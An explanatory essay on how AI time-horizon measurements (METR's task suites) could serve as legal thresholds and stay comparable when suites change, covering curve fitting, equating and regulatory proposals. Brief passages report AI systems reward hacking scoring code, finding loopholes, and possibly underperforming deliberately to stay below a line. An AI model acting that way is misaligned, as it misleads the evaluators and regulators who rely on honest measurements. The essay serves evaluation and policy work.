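# Keeping AI time-horizon measurements comparable when a regulator's task suite changes

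## Time horizons, task suites and legal lines

In January 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, raised its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 121 minutes. The model, released in April 2025, had not changed, but METR had revised its task suite and moved its tests to different software (METR 2026).

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given probability (50% unless otherwise stated). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the system runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to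 METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields differ.

Time horizons are attractive as a measure because their unit is hours of human work. This puts a system as weak as GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, on the same scale as one that can do a day's programming. By contrast, a score of 70% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) means little to anyone who has not seen the questions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart of horizons against release dates helped to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

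A legislature might therefore want to attach duties or a prohibition to a horizon, for example by requiring a licence for any system above a given number of hours. That number is the legal line. If the line had been two hours, the January revision would have moved o3 across it without any change to the model. Both estimates also have wide margins of error. A regulator would face such shifts repeatedly, because each suite version, meaning one fixed set of tasks with its scoring rules, agent software and human times, goes out of date and has to be replaced. Replacing one version with the next is a refresh, and putting the results of both on one scale is linking.

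### How a horizon is measured

METR's current suite has 228 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplies 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each, and the remaining 66 are "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person seconds. One short task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which took people 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another when the rules can only be inferred from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial back-testing tool much faster. Each task comes with written instructions and code that scores the result.

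METR measures human time by paying people to attempt the tasks. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, work in the same environment as the AI agents, and earn bonuses for success and speed. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and rely on an expert's estimate, which affects any later conversion into hours. For the eight-hour research problems, METR instead fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

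To test an AI system, METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, and tunes the combination on a small development set that does not count toward the result. It then makes six independent runs at every task in the test set, because the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Scoring code marks each run as a pass or a fail, using a preset threshold for tasks with graded scores. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the system satisfied the scoring code without doing the work, and correct the marks. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per system.

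What remains is a table of passes and failures against human times. Success rates fall as tasks lengthen, and they fall roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two costs a system about as much as going from two to four. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this pattern:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the system passes a task of human time *t*, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, whatever the slope. The fit uses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of sixteen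 times.

The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. METR, in an analysis of its modelling choices from March 2026, gives the general form, in which the horizon at probability *p* is

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and the 80% horizon is therefore *h* multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/*β*. Take an invented system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The odds that it passes a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then simply two hours divided by the task's human time.

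| Human time of task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% figure. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 50% horizons were four to six times their 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The gap can be much wider for strong systems. METR's March figures give Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and arithmetic from the same analysis gives an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. If a statute gave a number of hours without a success rate, the developer of such a system could argue for either figure. A regulator might prefer a success rate nearer 100% for a safety rule, but METR does not publish a 99%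 horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones could change the result substantially.

Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ enormously in how hard they are for a machine, and the curve doesn't show this either. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

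### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Examiners have long had to compare people who sat papers with different questions, and their standard tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability on one shared scale. Applied to AI, the tasks are the questions and the systems are the test-takers. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. It makes the probability of success depend on nothing except ability minus difficulty:

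$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where *θ* is the ability of the system and *b* the difficulty of the task. The unit of both is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A system of ability 1 that attempts a task of difficulty 0 is one logit ahead. Its odds are *e* to the power 1, or 2.72 to 1, and its probability of success is 73%. Give the same system a task of difficulty 3 and it is two logits behind, with odds of 0.135 to 1 and a probability of 12%. Where ability equals difficulty the chance is even.

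The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to the ability and to both difficulties in the example leaves the two probabilities at 73% and 12%. If two regulators estimated difficulties for separate suites, each could report an ability of 1 and the two figures could represent quite different abilities. Calibration means estimating task difficulties from the results of many systems, and a fresh calibration of a new suite sets its own zero. The new results alone don't show how far that zero lies from the old one, so finding the distance requires tasks or systems that both suites share.

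METR's curve is closely related to this model, and Kwa and colleagues describe the differences. Ordinary item response theory estimates each task's difficulty from the test-takers' results. METR instead sets difficulty equal to the logarithm of the task's human time and estimates only the system's parameters, so a system's ability is the logarithm of its horizon and converts directly into hours. METR also gives each system its own slope, while the Rasch model uses one slope for all. If all systems do share one slope, METR's formula becomes a Rasch model with ability *β* ln *h* and difficulty *β* ln *t*. At slope 1, the invented system above has an ability of 4.79 (the logarithm of 120 minutes) and a 30-minute task has a difficulty of 3.40. The gap of 1.39 logits gives the 80% in the table. At the same slope, doubling the horizon adds 0.69 logits, and o3's move from 94 to 121 minutes adds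 about a quarter of a logit.

The shared slope also improves predictions. In its March analysis, METR fitted several kinds of curve, each time leaving out one family of tasks and then predicting the results on it, and the version with a common slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian, using their own scoring, also found that the common slope beat METR's standard form on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

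With METR's shortcut, each system's horizon depends only on its own runs, so a new release doesn't change the figures for older systems, and there is no separate step to convert abstract abilities into hours. But the shortcut assumes that all two-hour tasks are equally hard, which the GPT-5 results contradict. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption. In their fuller model, each task has its own difficulty, which is partly predicted by human time, and the remainder is treated as a property of the task or its family. For a single, unchanging suite, the choice between the two approaches may matter little, since unusually hard and unusually easy tasks of the same length partly cancel out. It matters a great deal once a regulator starts to swap tasks. If the regulator replaces a two-hour task that every system fails with a two-hour task that every system passes, the human times stay the same but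 every horizon goes up.

### Why a suite has to change

The most pressing reason to change a suite is saturation, when the best systems pass nearly every task and the suite can no longer measure them. METR released its enlarged suite at the end of January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated. Since 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of estimates, the page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

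A logistic fit needs failures to locate the task length at which success drops to 50%, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. For a very capable system, there is almost no data at the long end of the curve, so the estimate begins to depend on odd results on much shorter tasks. In its March analysis, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the procedure could fit a steeper curve. A developer close to a legal line could hardly accept a measurement that falls when performance improves, and neither could a regulator. The only remedy is to add longer and harder tasks.

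Some tasks also turn out to be faulty. METR's January revision removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and altered others, generally because a description was confusing, a system could easily game the scoring code, or the scoring code had errors. These faults tend to surface only after many systems have attempted a task, and as systems become more inventive they find loopholes that earlier ones missed. A regulator that left a known fault in place for continuity would be enforcing a legal line with a flawed measurement, but fixing the fault makes the task, strictly speaking, a different one.

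A task whose text or solution has leaked may also end up in the next model's training data, and a pass may then reflect memory. For this reason, METR keeps most of its tasks private, and when it tests open models through outside companies, it requires them to retain no data. About 15% of the suite is still public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When METR recalculated its horizons using only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench problems.

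This may well not be contamination, although it looks like it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model does well on other optimisation problems of the same kind. METR's interpretation is that a few tasks can change a horizon a lot. But a regulator can't tell from a high score on an exposed task whether the system learned the skill or the answer. When the system may have memorised the answer, replacing the task with an unseen one is safer.

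If a legal line imposes a ban or a licence above some number of hours, companies gain from low scores. METR has had less cause to worry about this, since companies that advertise long horizons gain from inflated scores. A company trying to stay below the line could use exposed tasks to choose which ones its system should fail. METR already runs automated monitors for deliberate underperformance in its tests, and warns that capable models may moderate their own results. A regulator's suite would need protection against leaks at least as strict as METR's, and would probably need replacing more often.

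### Horizons as a legal test

Some researchers have proposed legal limits on how independently an AI system may act, but neither proposal below sets its limit in hours of human work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) would give each type of agent an "autonomy limit", the longest sequence of actions it may take before a human has to step in. This limit governs how a system is used, so a system with a long time horizon could comply by stopping often. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want mandatory testing before release and enforceable ceilings, comparable to emission standards, on a system's "agency", which they define as how rigidly it holds preferences, how far it proceeds without supervision and how persistently it pursues goals. They hope to measure all three from the model's internal activations,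 but their method has not yet been empirically validated.

Boddy and Joseph also object to measures like METR's because they think task-completion tests confuse intelligence with agency. This objection is strong against a law meant to limit systems' independence, but much weaker against one concerned with what a system could accomplish if someone set it to work, which is the purpose a time horizon suits. Kwa and colleagues come closest to naming a danger level in hours. They single out one month, or 167 working hours, as a horizon at which they could not rule out catastrophic harm, but they offer it as a forecast and do not propose it as a legal threshold.

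*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a regulatory threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. In existing law, that quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rather than a time horizon. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that they all trigger obligations based on training compute. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also use training compute thresholds, with monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP and a ban on training runs above 10^24.

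The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, comes slightly closer to using time horizons. It lists autonomous operation and long-horizon planning among the sources of systemic risk (CERNAI, 2026). The Code therefore treats both as matters to assess, but it sets no threshold in hours.

The bills before the US Congress in September 2026 used still other triggers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises several. The Frontier Act would require audits based on a company's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites CNBC's coverage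 that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes their bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes efforts to secure a similar ban in the United Kingdom.

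As of early October 2026, no law in force appears to use a time horizon as a binding threshold, and neither does any pending bill as its sponsors and the press have described it. Such descriptions can omit technical provisions, and an agency could later adopt a time-horizon threshold under its general powers. The Sanders–Casar bill might create a need for one. It covers systems whose capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Someone would have to decide whether a given system meets that description, and a time horizon is one of the few existing measures that compares machines with people in a unit a court could understand.

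Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. Regulating capabilities directly would be more natural, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. However, developers can obtain strong systems without crossing the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute when it runs. A horizon test would catch such systems, though late, because it measures only what they can do.

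A legal line based on time horizons would also lack the consistency of one based on compute. A count of 10^25 operations means the same next year as this year, whoever does the counting, but sixteen hours on one version of a suite may not equal sixteen hours on the next. A prosecution or a licence refusal could depend on the difference. The regulator, suite and legal line in the following sections are therefore a proposal, which assumes that some legislature decides to accept that burden.

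## What happened when METR changed its suite

In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0, the task suite used in its 2025 paper, with Time Horizon 1.1. It ran some of the same AI systems on both versions and published both sets of results, along with tests of why they differed. METR had no legal threshold to enforce and published no formula for converting old horizons into new ones, but its results give a good idea of how large the discrepancies would be for a regulator and what would cause them.

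### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. All the added tasks were HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original paper and that later passed its quality checks. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, which is 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. Where only the human time changed, an AI system faces the same work as before, but the task has a different position on the time axis. A system's horizon can therefore move even if it passes and fails exactly the same tasks.

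METR changed its suite mainly to add long tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the time-horizon estimates for strong systems more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. For the other 26, it relied on estimates of how long people would take.

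METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built in-house in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It changed the tasks and the software together, then ran extra tests to separate their effects. An agency that wants a clean comparison would change them at different times.

Of the 33 systems with a horizon on the old suite, METR re-estimated 14. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and METR skipped some because they had been far from the frontier when they came out. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software just before developers withdrew them. A regulator that links two versions of its suite by running the same reference systems on both would have to secure access to those systems in advance.

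### Old and new horizons

METR's comparison pairs old and new horizons for seven systems. The figures are in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
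| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

With a legal line at two hours, the suite change would have moved o3 from 26 minutes below the line to one minute above it. With a line at five hours, it would have moved Claude Opus 4.5 from 11 minutes below to 20 minutes above. All four intervals contain the relevant line, so none of the measurements could establish which side the system was on. An agency that relied on the central estimate would still have reached opposite decisions about the same system in the same year.

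A two-hour threshold would have left the status of some systems unclear. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on the old suite, and METR's January comparison has no new figure for it. A rise of just over 5% would have put it over the threshold, and all five 2025 systems in the table rose by at least 7%. Its developer could have cited the only published figure, while the regulator would have had good reason to think that figure out of date.

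The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell instead. Both would have dropped below a five-minute legal threshold, though nobody would set one that low. Because the new suite raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, adding a single percentage to every old horizon, or to the legal threshold, can't account for the change.

### New tasks, new software and luck

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. To test the software's effect, it ran five systems on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those five on the new tasks under both. Those three systems therefore have a horizon (again in minutes) for every combination of tasks and software. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure for the new tasks under Inspect is its Time Horizon 1.1 result from the table above.

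| System | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not published | not published |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not published | 320 |

METR's conclusion rests largely on the new tasks, where the software made almost no difference. But on the old tasks, the move to Inspect cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third and o3's by 17%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, from 122 minutes to 164. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. If software and tasks had separate, stable effects, those two percentages would be about the same. Much of the gap is probably due to chance, although some tasks may also have suited one scaffold better than the other.

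Besides comparing time horizons, METR compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria across the old suite, which METR considers reasonable evidence that the scaffold and prompts used with Vivaria got slightly better performance from them. For each task, METR also compared the two platforms across models. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks, which could easily happen by chance among 170. METR also examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic pattern.

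In its comparison, METR never ran the same system twice on the same tasks and software, so it is hard to say how much of any single change is luck. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, because its change of a third was larger than the change new tasks produced for most of the 2025 systems. A regulator could measure this noise and subtract it by running a few reference systems twice on each version.

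### Why the published intervals mislead here

METR observed that the new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals, as they do for six of the seven paired systems. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old interval's lower end of 4.0. This does not show that the change of suite made no detectable difference to the other six, because the intervals don't measure the effect of changing suites.

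METR builds its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly draws task families from the existing results, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a horizon to the sample. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the horizons gives the interval. The procedure simulates METR having written a different suite, and most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. If a suite contains several tasks that suit o3 unusually well, o3's horizon comes out high.

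When two suites share most of their tasks, however, they share most of that luck as well. Whatever flatters o3 in the 102 untouched tasks flatters it in both versions and largely cancels out when one horizon is compared with the other. What remains is the effect of the tasks that changed, plus run-to-run noise and any effect of the software. The uncertainty of the difference is therefore smaller than two separate intervals imply. The general formula, with *σ* for the standard error of each log horizon and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors, is

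$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\,\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

GPT-5's estimated time horizon, for example, rose 55% between the two versions of the suite, or 0.44 in natural-log units. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.36 in the same units. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.51, and the data would be compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a fourfold rise. With a correlation of 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the standard error would be 0.23 and the rise would be on the edge of statistical significance, with a range from roughly no change to 2.4 times the old estimate.

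METR cautions that its intervals for the growth trend are calculated as if the whole suite had been replaced, although the two versions overlap substantially, and it makes a similar point about the software comparison. The intervals for o3 on the old tasks overlap almost entirely, at 49 to 171 minutes under Vivaria and 39 to 150 under Inspect, yet METR's paired task-by-task test found a difference between the platforms. A regulator could also pair horizon estimates by drawing the shared tasks once per bootstrap round, using that draw for both versions, and recording the difference in horizon each time.

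### The new suite stretched the scale

Because horizon estimates rose for strong systems and fell for weak ones, the trend through them became steeper. METR's estimate of how long horizons take to double fell from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated faster progress as the most relevant news in the update. Some of that acceleration, though, came from re-measuring systems that already existed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without rigid selection criteria, and it accepts a slight change in the quantity it estimates in exchange for a better suite. That is a reasonable choice for a research group, but an agency that did the same would be changing which systems a law covers.

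The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR calculated it by combining the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new horizons of all later systems, with nothing linking the two sets. If the horizons of the three oldest systems had fallen on the new suite, as those of the GPT-4 versions did, the long-run doubling time would have been shorter too.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to estimate the relation between the two suites directly. The paper audits whether public records can support forecasts of AI progress, and one part of it takes seven systems with horizons on both versions and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

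$$\ln h_{\text{new}} = a + b \ln h_{\text{old}}$$

If the slope *b* is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and adding one number, the link constant, to every result on the log scale is enough to convert them. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a system with twice another's horizon on the old suite has 2.3 times its horizon on the new one (2.03 to 2.6 times across the interval). The new suite spreads systems further apart, so a constant alone would convert some horizons wrongly.

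According to Costa, a study of seven systems has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only when the difference is about 0.25 or more. If the true slope were 1.206, the study would find a statistically significant difference about 63% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread, more than twice as many as METR re-estimated, although choosing systems to cover the old range could reduce that number.

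The paper is a single-author preprint. It uses ordinary least squares, which treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's intervals for them span a factor of three or more. Costa says a model allowing for error in both versions would be better. Errors in the old horizons would usually flatten the fitted slope, making 1.206 an underestimate, but errors shared by the two versions could bias the slope in either direction.

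The bigger worry is that the slope depends so much on GPT-4. A least-squares fit to the seven pairs in METR's January table gives a slope of about 1.26, close to Costa's. Without the two GPT-4 versions the slope is 1.03, and the changes in the other five systems' horizons look very much like a uniform rise of about 23%. Costa's slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when he left out any one system, but every one of those fits still included at least one GPT-4 version. The GPT-4 horizons are also especially unstable. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so in that range a small change in ability produces a large change in horizon. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in that range on both suites.

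Suppose an agency had wanted to adjust its legal lines to keep their meaning on the new suite. Using the five recent systems and a uniform 23% rise, a two-hour line becomes 2 hours 27 minutes and a five-hour line becomes 6 hours 8 minutes. As on the old suite, o3 is then below the two-hour line, GPT-5 is above it, and Claude Opus 4.5 is below the five-hour line. Using all seven systems and the steeper slope, the two-hour line becomes 2 hours 25 minutes and the five-hour line becomes 7 hours 40 minutes. The two conversions nearly agree for the two-hour line, where there are plenty of systems, but differ by about an hour and a half for the five-hour line, which is closer to where a law about frontier systems would most likely draw its line.

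Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with its successor MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. Six systems had scores on both. In logits the slope was 0.976, so the new exam looked harder by a constant amount. In raw percentages the slope was 1.312, and in logarithms of the score it was 1.984. Whether the change looks like a simple shift or a severe distortion therefore depends on the scale. Costa calls this a stress test and does not claim that the two exams measure the same thing. If an agency replaced a suite this thoroughly, its choice of scale would largely determine the result of any conversion, so it would have to justify that choice before seeing the scores.

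### A correction that changed no tasks

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical fit, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR had not changed any tasks or rerun any systems. The page of current estimates had listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex for only eleven days.

The error was a penalty on steep curves. METR meant to maximise the weighted log-likelihood *ℓ* of the observed results over the horizon *h* and slope *β*. The code instead maximised

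$$C \cdot \ell(h, \beta) - \beta^2$$

with *C* set to 10. Penalties of this kind, known as regularization, are common in statistical software, where they guard against overconfident fits. Here the penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong system, which passes most of the suite, a shallower curve takes longer to come down to 50%, so the horizon came out too long. For a weak system the error tended to shorten the horizon. The 80% horizons came out too low across the board. METR has since set *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

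This error had stretched the scale in the same direction as the new tasks appeared to. Costa's figures for the new suite date from August, after the correction, which may explain why his slope is lower than the one from METR's January table.

A cut of 20% is larger than the rise that the new suite gave Claude Opus 4.5. That system's time horizon was 320 minutes in January, so a cut of just over 6% would have put it back under a five-hour line. For o3, at 121 minutes, a 1% cut would have put it back under the two-hour line. If a statute had identified each suite version by its tasks, scoring rules, agent software and human times, the agency's results would have changed on 3 March with no new version to announce. The law therefore has to fix the fitting code as well, and provide a way to correct it. Such corrections take less work than a new suite, because an agency that keeps its records of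 passes and failures can refit every system, including those that their developers have withdrawn.

### The November update

METR issued a further update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

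The longer tasks should ease saturation, but the open-ended ones raise a harder problem for comparing versions of the suite. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they continue to improve quickly on coding. If a regulator moved its suite toward work of this kind, horizons could fall sharply for every system, and a developer above a regulatory threshold might drop below it without having changed anything. Results would also depend on who does the scoring, so a later panel with stricter or more lenient judges would shift them again.

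## Deciding what must stay the same between versions

Before a regulator changes its task suite, it has to decide what the common scale should measure. Suppose a law sets a threshold of eight hours. That could mean eight hours of the kind of work in the suite legislators saw, or eight hours of whatever work the current suite contains. If the regulator then adds open-ended tasks and every measured horizon falls, the drop is an error that linking should remove under the first reading, but evidence that the systems can do less than earlier measurements suggested under the second.

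Statistics can't settle what must stay the same between versions of a task suite. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every AI evaluation presupposes a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one. When they analysed the same benchmark results under several such theories, they got systematically different interpretations. For a legal threshold, it makes more sense to hold the level of capability fixed, because legislators who choose eight hours are choosing a level of capability that worries them, and that level doesn't change when an agency changes its tasks.

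### The conditions for equating

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, use "equating" only for the strictest kind of linking between scores from different test versions, after which it does not matter which version a test-taker took. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists six conditions for equating, which Holland and Dorans compiled in 2006 from decades of earlier work.

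Both versions must measure the same underlying ability, and test-takers must sit them under the same conditions. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect changed the conditions slightly. Conditions also include the stakes. In 1992, researchers gave 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces both the military's entrance test and a survey from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal programme that tracks school achievement. The statistical link between the two tests was precise, but the applicants knew that nothing depended on the survey and may not have tried hard at it. Horizons measured before a regulator's law took effect would pose the opposite problem, because developers still wanted high scores then.

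The versions must also be highly and equally reliable. Reliability is how far differences in scores reflect real differences between test-takers rather than error. METR deliberately broke this condition when it refreshed its suite to make estimates for strong systems more precise.

A conversion between versions is symmetric if converting an old result into a new one and back returns the original number. Ordinary regression fails this test. Costa's method, which predicts new horizons from old ones, converts a five-hour threshold to 7 hours 40 minutes when fitted to the seven pairs in METR's January table. Predicting old horizons from new ones and inverting the formula gives 7 hours 57 minutes. Equating methods avoid this discrepancy by matching the distributions of the two sets of results. For the same seven pairs, matching the mean and spread of the log horizons gives 7 hours 48 minutes,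 whichever direction is fitted.

The conversion must also come out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measuring how far a conversion falls short of this by the typical gap between each subgroup's conversion and the overall one. Conversions between the two main US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, differ for male and female students, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total in the comparison but only a quarter of the ACT total. Similarly, the conversion between METR's two suites changes depending on whether the GPT-4 versions are included.

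A high correlation between versions is weak evidence that their measurements are comparable. Dorans has argued that testers should convert scores between different tests only if the correlation is at least 0.866, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. METR's seven pairs of log horizons correlate at 0.99, although some individual horizons changed by more than half. When systems' horizons range from a few minutes to five hours, almost any two suites will rank them in roughly the same order. Moses and Dorans found that conversions of American school districts' average scores differed between states even at correlations of 0.98 or more.

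### Why strict equating is almost out of reach

The remaining condition is equity, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord defined in 1980. It requires that test-takers at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version. Having the same expected score on both is not enough, because the whole spread of possible scores must match:

$$\Pr(\text{converted old result} \le y \mid \theta) = \Pr(\text{new result} \le y \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } y$$

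Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *y* is any result on the new scale. The spread of results matters because it can affect which suite a developer prefers. Suppose a system has a true horizon of ten hours and the legal line is eight hours. METR's intervals for Claude Opus 4.5, read as 95% intervals, imply a standard error of about 0.62 on the log scale for the old suite and 0.37 for the new one. With errors of that size and no bias, the system has a 36% chance of scoring below the line on the old suite and a 27% chance on the new one, so its developer would prefer the old suite. The developer of a system with a true horizon of 6 hours 24 minutes, which is proportionally as far below the line, would prefer the new suite because it is less likely to put the system over the line by mistake.

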